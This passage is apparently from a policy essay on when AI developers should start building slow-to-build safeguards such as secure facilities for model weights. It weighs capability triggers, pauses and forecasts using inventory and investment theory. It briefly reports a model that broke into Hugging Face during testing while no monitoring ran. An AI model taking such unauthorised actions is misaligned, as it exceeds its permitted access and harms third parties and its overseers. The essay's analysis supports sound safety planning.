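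Under METR's rule, the model that set off the trigger stays behind inadequate security throughout the pause. The pause prevents the developer from creating more dangerous weights, but a thief can still steal the existing ones. To meet the stricter rule, the developer has to delete the model or stop before training it. It can stop beforehand only if it has enough warning, which is why triggers are set below the dangerous level. The claim that starting late does not reduce safety is therefore true only if the pause begins before the dangerous weights exist.

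The length of the pause was a known problem from the start. METR wrote that the most extreme capabilities might require scientific advances in safety and security that nobody could predict the timing of, and that a developer might commit to "an indefinite pause" in that case. A small company could face a long pause even if the remaining work were ordinary engineering. Painter recalled being told that a 30-person developer might have to halt its research and move the whole team onto security.

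By February 2026 Karnofsky was applying this to Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he reported that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or prioritizing security so far above everything else that the effect would be similar.

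The published lead times are roughly consistent with that. If the capability is two years away and the developer starts building the safeguards now, RAND's example lead time of five years for measures against the strongest attackers implies a pause of about three years. Nevo's estimate of two to three years, which assumes a government programme, implies a pause of a year at most. If the developer instead waited for the trigger and had no earlier warning, it would have to pause for the full lead time in either case.

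Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should pause on its own. He now says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies he helped design. He says the goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that people could easily read Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. His 2024 primer included delay, where needed, in its definition of an if-then commitment. Without the pause, such a commitment may still speed up work on safeguards, but it no longer guarantees that nobody will be exposed if a safeguard is late.

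The prospect of a long pause also makes it harder to trust a developer's judgment that it has not reached the trigger. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring a threshold crossed would have obliged the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. GovAI lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. Safeguards that take longer to build would require longer pauses, so the pressure is greatest for the safeguards that most need an early start.

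Painter's remedy is to shorten the lead time. He told an audience of security researchers that faster progress in their field would make it less likely that a developer ends up with a dangerous model and no way to protect it. Until the lead time shrinks, a developer that waits for the trigger before building security that can keep out state attackers has to be willing to pause before it has trained a model worth stealing, and to stay paused until the security is ready, which could take five years by RAND's figure.

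## The case for setting the trigger earlier

The length of a pause depends partly on where the developer sets the trigger. If a safeguard takes two years to build, the developer can set the trigger for starting construction at the capability level models reach about two years before they become dangerous. On this view, long lead times are a reason to set triggers earlier rather than abandon them.

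The Carnegie Endowment primer proposed a buffer, under which safeguards are required when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, rather than when it is clearly present. Its reason was that practical tests are easier than the real task, so a model can pass them while still being unable to guide anyone to a weapon. A developer whose safeguards take years to build would need a much wider buffer to cover construction as well. To decide where the buffer should start, the developer needs a leading indicator, something it can measure now that tends to rise before the dangerous capability appears.

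### The reorder point

A bakery that uses ten bags of flour a day and waits 14 days for a delivery has to close for two weeks if it orders when the last bag is empty. Inventory theory, the study of how much stock to hold and when to replace it, has a standard rule for avoiding this. The bakery should reorder when its stock equals the amount it expects to use during delivery plus a safety margin:

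$$R = uL + S,$$

where $u$ is daily use, $L$ is the delivery time and $S$ is the margin. With a margin of 30 bags, the bakery reorders at 170.

For an AI developer, the stock is the gap between current models and the dangerous level. Progress uses up the gap, and the delivery time is the lead time of the safeguard. Some measures of AI capability grow by a roughly constant percentage rather than a constant amount, so it is simplest to count the gap in doublings. If the measure doubles every $d$ months, it will double $L/d$ times during a build of $L$ months. With $H$ for the dangerous level and $m$ for a safety margin, also in doublings, the trigger belongs at

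$$T = \frac{H}{2^{\,L/d\,+\,m}}.$$

Because the lead time is in the exponent, a small change in it moves the trigger a long way. If the measure doubles every four months and we ignore the margin, the dangerous level is about 1.7 times the trigger for a filter that takes three months to build, and 512 times the trigger for a facility that takes three years. A policy with one trigger for both would either start work on the filter years too early or open the facility years too late.

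The trigger also has to allow for the time between tests. A bakery that counts its bags only on Mondays may take a week to notice that it has passed the reorder point, so it has to add a week to the delivery time. Likewise, a developer that tests its models every six months should add six months to $L$.

A developer's safety margin has to cover a different kind of error from a bakery's. The bakery's margin mostly covers daily variation in use, which partly cancels out over time. If daily use typically varies by three bags, use over 14 days typically varies by only about 11 bags ($3\sqrt{14}$). But if the bakery's estimate of its average daily use is wrong by three bags, the error adds up to 42 bags over 14 days. A developer that misjudges $d$ makes this second kind of error, which grows in proportion to the lead time, so the slowest safeguards need the largest margins.

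### A trigger for a 160-hour danger level

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that the safeguard takes 24 months to build. Nobody has shown that any danger begins at 160 hours.

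METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and 88.6 days since 2024. Later estimates, including Anthropic's in *When AI builds itself* (2026), are close to four months. The table applies the formula to all three doubling times, with no safety margin, and shows which model had reached each trigger, according to METR's estimates.

| Assumed doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Trigger | Reached by |
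|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 3.7 | About 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (about 12 hours) |
| Four months | 6 | 2.5 hours | GPT-5, August 2025 (about 3.6 hours) |
| 88.6 days | 8.2 | About 32 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (one hour) |

Three developers with the same danger level, building project and test results would therefore have started work up to a year apart, or more if an earlier model had already passed 32 minutes. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent scores by up to 20 percent, but GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would both still reach their triggers.

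The cost of choosing the wrong rate is easy to work out. If the developer assumes a doubling time $d_a$ and the true one is $d_t$, the trigger gives a warning of

$$W = L \cdot \frac{d_t}{d_a}.$$

A developer that assumed a doubling time of 196.5 days when the true figure was 88.6 would get about 11 months of warning for a 24-month project, and would finish the facility 13 months too late. A developer that made the opposite mistake would get 53 months of warning and finish 29 months before the facility was needed. The first developer risks theft or a long pause, and the second pays to staff and guard a building early. The danger level $H$ does not appear in the formula, so these figures are the same for any $H$, provided the developer has placed $H$ correctly.

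The developer can also treat the fast rate as a worst case. If it thinks a doubling time of four months is most likely but wants to be ready for one of 88.6 days, it needs a margin of about 2.2 doublings, which moves the trigger from 2.5 hours to 32 minutes. Even without that margin, testing only every six months would move the trigger from 2.5 hours to about 53 minutes.

With longer lead times, the trigger soon becomes too low to be useful. With a four-month doubling time, a project that takes three years instead of two needs a trigger at a time horizon of 19 minutes. At five years, RAND's example for measures against the strongest states, the trigger falls to about 18 seconds, and GPT-4 had already reached about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Even with the slower doubling time of 196.5 days, the five-year trigger is about 15 minutes, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded by a factor of four. Under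 this formula, a developer should already have started on safeguards that take this long to build.

In the middle range, an early trigger is easier to check than a late one. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so a developer could not use that test to tell whether a model had reached 160 hours. The test can measure 12 hours, 2.5 hours and 32 minutes, and outsiders can look up the result.

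### The growth forecast inside the trigger

Setting an early trigger requires a value for $d$, which is a claim about how fast AI will improve. Triggers were supposed to let people agree without settling that question, but someone who expects progress to stall at a time horizon of 20 hours has no reason to accept a 2.5-hour trigger for a danger that arises at 160 hours.

A defender of waiting can reply that the developer needs to estimate only the rate of progress over two years, which is easier than estimating an arrival date. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, 7.3 doublings short of the dangerous level of 160 hours. Those doublings would take between 21 and 47 months, depending on which of METR's two rates of progress one believed, a spread of 26 months. From 12 hours, only 3.7 doublings remain, which would take between 11 and 24 months, a spread of 13.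 A developer that waits for the time horizon to rise before committing therefore has a shorter period to forecast.

The trigger also adjusts automatically if progress slows. It fires later or not at all, and the developer spends nothing in the meantime. A developer working to a calendar date has to notice the slowdown and persuade its executives to revise the plan.

In this example, though, the rate of progress is the hard part to forecast. METR's two figures come from the same test results but differ by more than a factor of two, because progress sped up during the period they cover. A developer that planned around the long-run average at the start of 2024 would have immediately faced the faster rate, and its 24-month safeguard would have been more than a year late. The rate could change again in the two years it takes to build such a safeguard. The reply is right that an early trigger requires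 less forecasting than a calendar plan, but the forecasting this avoids was not the main source of error.

Time horizons are also an imperfect indicator. They measure the length of tasks a model can complete, mostly in software and research engineering, and advising on weapons takes different skills. The easier tests in the Carnegie Endowment primer, such as questions about biology and chemistry, are more closely related to the danger, but passing one doesn't show whether the dangerous capability is three months or three years away. To estimate how many months of warning an easier test gives, the developer would need a record of how quickly earlier models moved from that test to the harder ones.

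### False alarms

The main objection to early triggers is that they will often fire for a danger that doesn't arrive. The lower the trigger, the longer the trend has to continue before capabilities reach the danger level. Suppose there is a one in ten chance at each doubling that progress stalls for good (an invented figure). The chance of reaching the danger level is then about 68 percent from a trigger 3.7 doublings below it, 53 percent from 6 doublings below, and 42 percent from 8.2 doublings below. For the five-year project with a four-month doubling time, the chance is 21 percent.

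Tests also produce false alarms. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that a model may do well because it has memorised similar problems, so test designers often try to keep questions and answers off the public web. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

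A developer can tolerate some false alarms, but each one makes the next warning harder to act on. In February 2025, a security chief using the 32-minute trigger would have had to ask for shielded buildings and new chips because a model could finish one-hour tasks half the time. If the slow rate had then proved right, the danger would not have arrived for almost four years. Executives who had paid for a facility for that reason would have good reason to doubt the next warning, and sceptics who signed the commitment because they expected it to cost little would feel misled. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because no developer has yet run a slow construction programme on an early trigger.

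The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger requires the developer to do. If it requires a pause in training, a single false alarm could make the company lose its market position, and its leaders will be under pressure to find that the trigger has not fired. If it only requires the developer to start building safeguards, the developer loses some money and can keep training. The natural arrangement is to start construction at a low capability level and require a pause close to the dangerous one. The early trigger then does not need to be right as often as the pause trigger.

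### Buffers in company policies

Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. This buffer was larger than the testing interval so that the company could not train past the dangerous level between tests.

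A buffer of that size allows time for testing but not for construction. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold gap would last about nine months. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger at one test, and the company would increase its effective compute fourfold before the next. That would leave a 1.5-fold gap, or about two months. A facility that takes 24 months to build would need a hundredfold gap at the same growth rate, before any allowance for testing. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

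Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used "early warning" tests, meant to flag that a model might reach a critical capability level before the company tested again. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that developers do on a finished model. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes a passage in which the company recognised that a model might reach the test threshold before the safeguards were ready. In that case, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or add protocols such as more precise early warning tests. More precise tests could identify a false alarm, but they would also use up the buffer between the warning and the critical level. A developer that responds to each warning with more precise tests can therefore reach that level before its safeguards are ready.

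OpenAI uses a different kind of margin. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives this as an example of an "appropriate safety margin". A developer with weak tests therefore starts its safeguards earlier than one with good tests, and the length of the margin depends on the tests rather than on how long the safeguards take to build.

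### From forecasts to likely crossings at OpenAI

OpenAI came closest to writing lead time into a policy. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) said that many safeguards for its upper risk levels, "e.g., hardening security", need adequate lead time, and promised research on how dangerous capabilities grow with scale so that the company could plan ahead. The "forecasted to reach" clause in its security rule also appeared in its rules for deployment and further development. A team would report to the company's leaders every month and test models whenever effective compute more than doubled, a much shorter interval than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

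The framework included a hypothetical case in which the team finds a better way to prompt a model and updates its projections. The team concludes that the next model will reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. The company's advisory group and chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has safeguards that would reduce the risk, and adds security against attackers who would now want to steal the model.

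Six months is enough time to develop a filter, but not to construct a shielded building. For the building, the forecast mainly lets the company stop before the dangerous weights exist, which is useful but does not avoid a pause. An early trigger also needs to specify how far ahead the team should forecast and how confident it must be before the duties apply, and the framework specified neither.

In April 2025, OpenAI narrowed its rule for when work on safeguards begins. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the company start when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal finding. This is earlier than waiting for a confirmed result, but it requires a particular system to judge. For the "high" level, OpenAI no longer promises to act on projections about models it has not begun to build. The main text now uses "forecasted to reach" only for the "critical"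 level, where such a forecast triggers extra safeguards during development.

The company also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, because it had not used them in running the framework. That was a reasonable simplification, but a lower level is the obvious place for an early trigger. METR records that Microsoft still grades each capability from low to critical, so it could start work on slow-to-build safeguards when a capability reaches "medium".

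OpenAI built an early trigger into one category, AI systems that improve AI research. A model reaches the "high" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "critical" level is fully automated research. OpenAI says the critical level requires large investments in safety research, operations and security, and that it must have made significant progress on them by the time it reaches "high". The "high" level therefore works like a reorder point, though OpenAI does not estimate how many months separate the two levels.

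For the same category, OpenAI gives two indicators of the critical level, and the choice between them affects how early work on a safeguard would begin. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is models improving by a whole generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer that waited for the lagging indicator would start work on a slow-to-build safeguard only after several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

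OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the critical levels, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. An early trigger cannot help much in that situation, because $L$ must include the time spent writing the requirements.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thinks the document, which dates mostly from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. She also reports that no monitoring was running on a model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that starts safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold has the same weakness, since it depends on the developer judging its own model correctly.

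The new version does not appear to be public yet. OpenAI was still applying the old one on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it and again before public release. Those reviews can hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, but they do not determine when work on those safeguards should start.

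### Estimated dates in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, goes further than the company policies. According to the passage that METR quotes, it requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, which means that a signatory always has a next tier to plan for.

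Under Measure 1.1 of the Code's safety and security chapter, a company's framework should also estimate when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and the company has to give its assumptions and uncertainties. The same measure calls for a broad description of the safeguards each tier will require. With this information and a lead time for each safeguard, a regulator could work out whether a company had started early enough, but the Code does not call for lead times.

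The public has less information about timing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company describes as a public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code, sets out three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. It gives no date for reaching any tier. The full version may contain these estimates, and a company might reasonably keep them private because they reveal how fast it expects its own models to improve.

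## The case for starting on a forecast

Models have already passed the early trigger that the reorder rule sets for a five-year project. The people who have worked most on SL5 want developers to begin such projects now, without waiting for any test result.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* argues that "preserving optionality for SL5 by 2028/2029 requires starting now". It says a developer will need SL5 when it comes close to fully automating AI research, because states would then have strong reasons to steal its models. For the timing, it cites OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei, who has said that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation builds the next by itself. On its IST page, the Task Force says that developers on the default path will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

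Counted from March 2026, when the draft came out, the forecasts place the need for SL5 in 2027 or 2028. If both the forecasts and the Task Force's plan are right, SL5 will arrive anywhere from just in time to two years late.

RAND based its argument on the possibility of rapid progress, not on a predicted date. It warned in a 2024 report that if AI systems improve rapidly over the next few years, adequate security will need investments "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. Nevo argued similarly in his essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from the strongest states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. Neither RAND nor Nevo said how probable rapid progress was, or how probable it would have to be to justify the expense.

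An essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, defends the opposite approach, if-then commitments, because they avoid arguments about timing. But it also calls for governments to set up the legal framework early. If they wait for a tripwire and legislation then takes another 24 months, it may come too late. The Task Force makes the same argument about constructing a building.

### How likely the need has to be

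Let $T$ be the date when the developer first needs the safeguard, which nobody knows in advance, and $L$ the lead time. Let $k$ be what the developer saves for each year it postpones the start, and $d$ what it loses for each year in which the need has arrived and the safeguard has not. If work starts at date $s$, the safeguard is ready at $s + L$. Leaving out costs that are the same whenever work starts, the expected cost is

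$$C(s) = -ks + d\,E[\max(0,\ s + L - T)].$$

The first term is the saving from postponement. The second is the expected length of the unready period, priced at $d$ a year. Postponing the start a little longer always saves money at the rate $k$, but it lengthens the unready period only if the need arrives before the safeguard is finished. The slope of the cost is therefore

$$C'(s) = -k + d\,P(T \le s + L).$$

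While the slope is negative, waiting is worthwhile. The probability can only rise as $s$ moves later, so the slope changes sign at most once, and the cheapest moment to start is when

$$P(T \le s + L) = \frac{k}{d}.$$

The developer should start building the safeguard once the chance of needing it within one lead time reaches the ratio of the yearly saving to the yearly loss.

Suppose a secure facility costs $10 billion and takes three years to build. (All the money figures and probabilities in this example are invented.) Each year of postponement saves $1 billion, perhaps half of it interest on the $10 billion and half the cost of guarding and staffing a building that nobody needs yet. Each year that the developer needs the facility but doesn't have it costs $20 billion. Finishing a year too early therefore wastes $1 billion, while finishing a year too late costs $19 billion, the $20 billion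 loss less the $1 billion saved. The expected costs are equal, at $0.95 billion each, when the chance of being late is 5 percent, which is the ratio of the $1 billion saving to the $20 billion loss.

Suppose one executive puts the chance of needing the facility within three years at 60 percent, and a sceptical colleague puts it at 8 percent. Despite their disagreement, both should support starting now, because both estimates are above 5 percent. The table shows the result for other values of the loss, with the saving fixed at $1 billion.

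| Loss per unready year | Chance needed to start | Executive at 8 percent | Executive at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 5 percent | Starts | Starts |
| $5 billion | 20 percent | Waits | Starts |
| $3.3 billion | 30 percent | Waits | Starts |
| $1.5 billion | 67 percent | Waits | Waits |

The two sides' disagreement about AI affects the decision only if a year in which the safeguards are needed but not ready would cost between about $1.7 billion and $12.5 billion. Both would start building now if the cost were higher and wait if it were lower.

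The start rule needs much less than a predicted date. If the sceptic thinks the need is equally likely to arrive in any year, 8 percent over three years is about 2.7 percent a year, and the chance reaches 50 percent only after 25 years. Someone can therefore believe that the capability is probably 25 years away and still have good reason to start building this year. Longer projects lower the annual probability needed to justify starting. For RAND's example of a five-year project, the same sceptic would put the chance of needing the facility before it could open at 13 percent, and even someone who allows only about 1 percent a year is at the threshold.

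A developer would redo the calculation as evidence comes in. If nothing happens for a year and the sceptic still sees a 2.7 percent annual chance, the chance over three years remains 8 percent. With a 30 percent threshold, the sceptic would keep waiting until a test result pushed the estimate up, which is the same as waiting for a trigger. So the case for waiting in the earlier sections is correct for someone who thinks that early arrival is unlikely and that being late would have fairly minor consequences.

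By the sceptic's own estimate, the facility has a 92 percent chance of standing idle on opening day, so a board that approved it would probably see a false alarm, even though it had made the right decision given what it knew. The rule also leaves out budget limits. A company that saw an 8 percent chance of each of ten unrelated dangers, each with its own $10 billion remedy, could not start all ten, and would have to rank them by how much the expected loss from delay exceeded the saving. This is less of a problem for secure facilities than for safeguards that address only one danger, because many threats call for the same weight security, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out.

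### What a year of waiting could teach

The start rule counts only $k$ as the benefit of waiting a year. But the developer might also learn during that year that it will never need the facility, which would save the whole $10 billion. Economists call the value of this possible saving the option value of waiting, because the right to invest later resembles a financial option.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, explained it with a plan to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building would do permanent damage, whereas a decision to put off building can be reversed at any time. The government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. Their model, published in a journal in 1986, has a project whose benefits $V$ drift up or down at random, with average growth $\alpha$ and volatility $\sigma$, and a fixed cost $F$. With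 a discount rate $\rho$, the best policy is to invest when

$$V = F \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\varepsilon(\varepsilon - 1) + \alpha\varepsilon = \rho.$$

In one of their cases, benefits don't grow on average, and the variance $\sigma^2$ and the discount rate are both 2 percent a year. Then $\varepsilon = 2$, so the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The right to undertake a project later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, even if the project would only break even today.

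Applied crudely to the secure facility, a requirement that benefits be twice the costs would raise the threshold from 5 to 10 percent, and the sceptic would wait. But McDonald and Siegel's project is finished as soon as the investor pays for it, so an investor who waits gives up some income but can still have the project as soon as it becomes valuable. A developer that waits may not have the facility ready when it is needed. Delaying the canal is also fully reversible, while weights that a thief copies before the facility is ready cannot be recovered.

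In a variation on the $10 billion example, the value of waiting depends on how much the developer must commit before it learns whether it needs the facility. Suppose the need will arrive in exactly three years or never, and the developer will find out which in one year. If it waits and then learns that it needs the facility, it builds a year late, at a total cost of $30 billion. The sceptic puts the chance of this at 8 percent, so the expected cost of waiting is $2.4 billion. If the developer starts now and can't stop, it pays $10 billion for certain, and starting is worthwhile only if the chance of needing the facility is above 33 percent. But if the first year's work costs only $1 billion and the developer can cancel when the news comes, starting now costs the sceptic $1.72 billion on average, which is less than waiting, and the threshold falls back to about 5 percent.

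The option value of waiting is large when decisive news is coming soon and the project can't be cancelled. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay*, a paper on how a lag affects the investment threshold, treats the chance to abandon a project before completion as an option in its own right. A slow project gives its owner more opportunities to use that option, which is one reason to do the cheap steps early. Waiting a year would also gain the developer very little if it learned nothing decisive for five years.

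Economists disagree about how a long construction time affects the value of waiting, and their answers depend on what they assume happens to an investor who is late. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, modelled a factory that costs $6 million, takes at least six years to build, and earns nothing until it is complete. The owner can stop and resume at no cost. If the factory could be built instantly, the owner should start once a finished one is worth $8.6 million. With the six-year build, that threshold rises to $11 million, and increasing the volatility from 20 to 40 percent raises it to $24.5 million. In this model, a long lead time is a reason for more caution because the owner waits years for any return.

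Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, found nearly the opposite for a firm like an electricity company, which has to meet demand that grows unpredictably. Unused capacity costs the company $100 per kilowatt a year, and unmet demand costs it $250. If a plant takes one year to build, greater uncertainty about demand can delay the next plant by about a year. If it takes eight years, greater uncertainty brings the next plant slightly forward. Their explanation applies directly to safeguards. A company that can build instantly can fix any shortage at once, so the only risk it faces is being stuck with a plant nobody needs. A company with an eight-year lead time also risks a shortage, and the two risks roughly offset each other.

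They also proved that with a discount rate of zero, uncertainty has no effect on when to build once the lead time passes a certain length, about ten months on their figures. By their formula, if a shortage cost 20 times as much as a surplus, roughly as in the $10 billion example, that length would be about six weeks. The figure depends on the size and growth of an electricity company, so it is only a hint about data centres. But it is clear enough that the more a shortage costs relative to a surplus, the shorter the lead time at which the usual argument for waiting no longer holds.

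Later work narrows this result but doesn't overturn it. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) solved a modified version of an earlier model in which Bar-Ilan and William Strange had found a similar effect on timing. With a long enough lag, moderate uncertainty encourages investment and high uncertainty discourages it, and the range of uncertainty that encourages investment widens as the lag gets longer. In *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, Sarkar and Zhang (2013) found that a lag makes investors more cautious unless the project is easy enough to reverse or its value is growing fast enough. A secure data centre is hard to reverse, though its owner could still use it as an ordinary one, and its value as a safeguard would grow quickly if AI capabilities did.

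The electricity company's plant is a closer match for a secure facility than Majd and Pindyck's factory, since a developer without the facility suffers a loss that continues until the facility opens. But the company's demand grows on average, so it will eventually use any plant it builds too soon, whereas a developer might build for a capability that never comes. A developer that is unsure only of when the capability will come can largely ignore the value of waiting. If it suspects the capability will never come, it has to consider that value unless it can cancel the project cheaply.

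Another complication is that nobody has reliable odds for when an AI capability will arrive. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, studied an investor who does not know the true probabilities and plans for the worst of the plausible ones. When the investor trusts the odds, a lag speeds up investment in a project with a growing payoff, because the payoff will be larger by the time the project is finished. With a three-year lag and 10 percent growth, the project value at which it makes sense to invest falls by about a quarter. With enough doubt about the odds, the lag instead makes the investor wait longer.

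In Delaney's model, though, the worst case is a payoff that grows slowly. A finance director worried about an idle building would agree, but for a developer worried about theft the worst case is a capability that arrives early, and planning for that means starting sooner. Caution under ignorance therefore doesn't favour either side until someone decides which mistake is worse, which brings the argument back to $d$.

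### Building the wrong thing

Early designs may protect against the wrong attack, or may not work. If the RAND experts who think SL3 is enough against any attacker are right, an SL5 facility is unnecessary. If those who think nothing can hinder the strongest states are right, it is useless. The experts disagreed just as strongly about individual measures. Some thought that limiting how fast data can leave a system with access to the weights would be extremely useful and have little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive. A limit of this kind is central to the Task Force's design.

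The start rule can include this doubt. If the design has a chance $c$ of working, starting early prevents only that share of the loss on average, and the threshold becomes $k/(cd)$. In the $10 billion example, a 50 percent chance of failure raises the threshold from 5 to 10 percent. Doubts about the design matter most to people who already doubt the forecast. The sceptic should start only if the design is at least 62.5 percent likely to work, while the executive who puts the need at 60 percent should start even if it is only 8.4 percent likely to work.

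Waiting would remove some of these doubts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adopts only part of the US rules for secure rooms. Which part depends on whether the developer is guarding only against theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage, AI systems that act on their own, and theft of research ideas. In two years, a developer may know more about which of these threats it needs to guard against. The standard also states that new evidence may change its requirements.

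Waiting will not resolve other doubts. Crouzet and Eberly, economists at Northwestern University, compare investments of this sort to drug development. A company can find out whether a drug works only by running trials, and when spending is the only way to learn, greater uncertainty can raise investment. Majd and Pindyck describe an earlier model by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman with the same feature, in which the early stages of a project can be worth paying for even if the whole project looks like a loss. RAND's experts disagree largely about questions of this type. Watching models improve will not show whether a shielded building with a slow data link keeps out an intelligence service, so somebody has to build one and attack it.

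The reply is limited because a drug trial resolves the main question about the drug, while a test facility would show only whether the defences work. Whether the developer will need them depends on the progress of AI, which construction gives no information about. The objection is therefore a good reason not to build a full-sized site from an untested design, but a poor reason to delay the design and the tests.

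### What an unready year costs

The 5 percent threshold in the example depends almost entirely on the assumed $20 billion loss, which nobody has measured. The threshold is much higher for Bar-Ilan and colleagues' electricity company. Counting 5 percent interest on a price of $1,000 per kilowatt, finishing a year early costs the company $150 per kilowatt and finishing a year late costs $200. By the start rule, it should begin a single plant only when the chance of needing the plant within the construction time reaches 43 percent. Under the same rule, a developer should start on far weaker evidence only if being late is far worse for it than a power shortage is for an electricity company.

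Even a very rough estimate of $d$ can settle the matter. The sceptic at 8 percent needs to know only whether an unready year costs more or less than $12.5 billion. Karnofsky looked for threats that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. If the theft of a dangerous model's weights could lead to damage on that scale, the sceptic should start when the chance of such damage in a year of weak security is above one in eight. That chance is still difficult to judge, but security professionals have more evidence for estimating the chance of a theft than anyone has for estimating the date of a capability.

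The loss may not build up evenly, however. A state that has been preparing for years might copy the weights in the first week, after which further delay does little extra harm. Suppose an unready developer suffers a single $20 billion loss as soon as the need arises. Starting a year later then matters only if the need arises in the extra year without protection. For the sceptic that chance is about 2.5 percent, an expected loss of $0.5 billion, so waiting is better. For the executive at 60 percent, assuming a constant annual chance again, it is 10.5 percent, an expected loss of $2.1 billion, so starting is better. The sceptic would need to expect about $40 billion in damage to justify starting. The even-handed result in the first row of the table is therefore less secure. It holds best when a long exposure is much worse than a short one, for example because the developer trains a new model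 every few months or has to pause until the facility opens.

The decision to start also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Nevo points out that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a company's model to exploit in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not change. Suppose the $20 billion is the loss to everybody and the developer bears a tenth of it. Its own $d$ is then $2 billion, its threshold is 50 percent, and the sceptic no longer starts. If it bears less than a twentieth, it loses less from an unready year than it saves by postponing, and on purely financial grounds it would never build the facility, even after the capability arrived.

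Even with a better forecast, that developer would change its decision only if it bore a larger share of the loss, whether through liability, regulation or its own concern for the public. The start rule therefore gives a government a much earlier date than it gives a company, even when both accept the same forecast.

### Forecasters with something to gain

The forecasts behind "starting now" come largely from people with an interest in them. The Task Force relies on OpenAI and on Anthropic's chief executive, and AI companies raise money on the expectation that their models will soon be enormously capable. The Task Force's acknowledgements also list the security chief of OpenAI, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the heads of start-ups that sell security technology, including Tinfoil and ZeroRISC. All of them could expect larger budgets or more customers if developers took the Task Force's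 advice. According to the acknowledgements, a listing does not imply endorsement. Nobody has shown that these interests changed any estimate, but a sceptical board would still be right to give the forecasts less weight.

Marking them down need not change the decision. Suppose the board gives a one-in-ten chance that the companies' forecasts are sound, in which case it accepts a 60 percent probability of needing the facility within three years. Otherwise it thinks the probability is 2 percent. Its overall estimate is

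$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.078,$$

which is almost the same as the sceptic's 8 percent and above the 5 percent threshold. To stay below 5 percent, the board would have to give the companies' forecasts about a one-in-twenty chance of being right.

The companies' interests also conflict. A chief executive who tells investors that automated research is two years away gains from the forecast, but would lose by putting it in a security plan that required the company to spend $10 billion at once. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, to find that no model had reached a threshold, came from the same concern about cost. A forecast is better evidence when a company spends its own money acting on it than when it only announces it. To learn what a developer really expects, an outsider could compare its public predictions with its building permits and chip orders.

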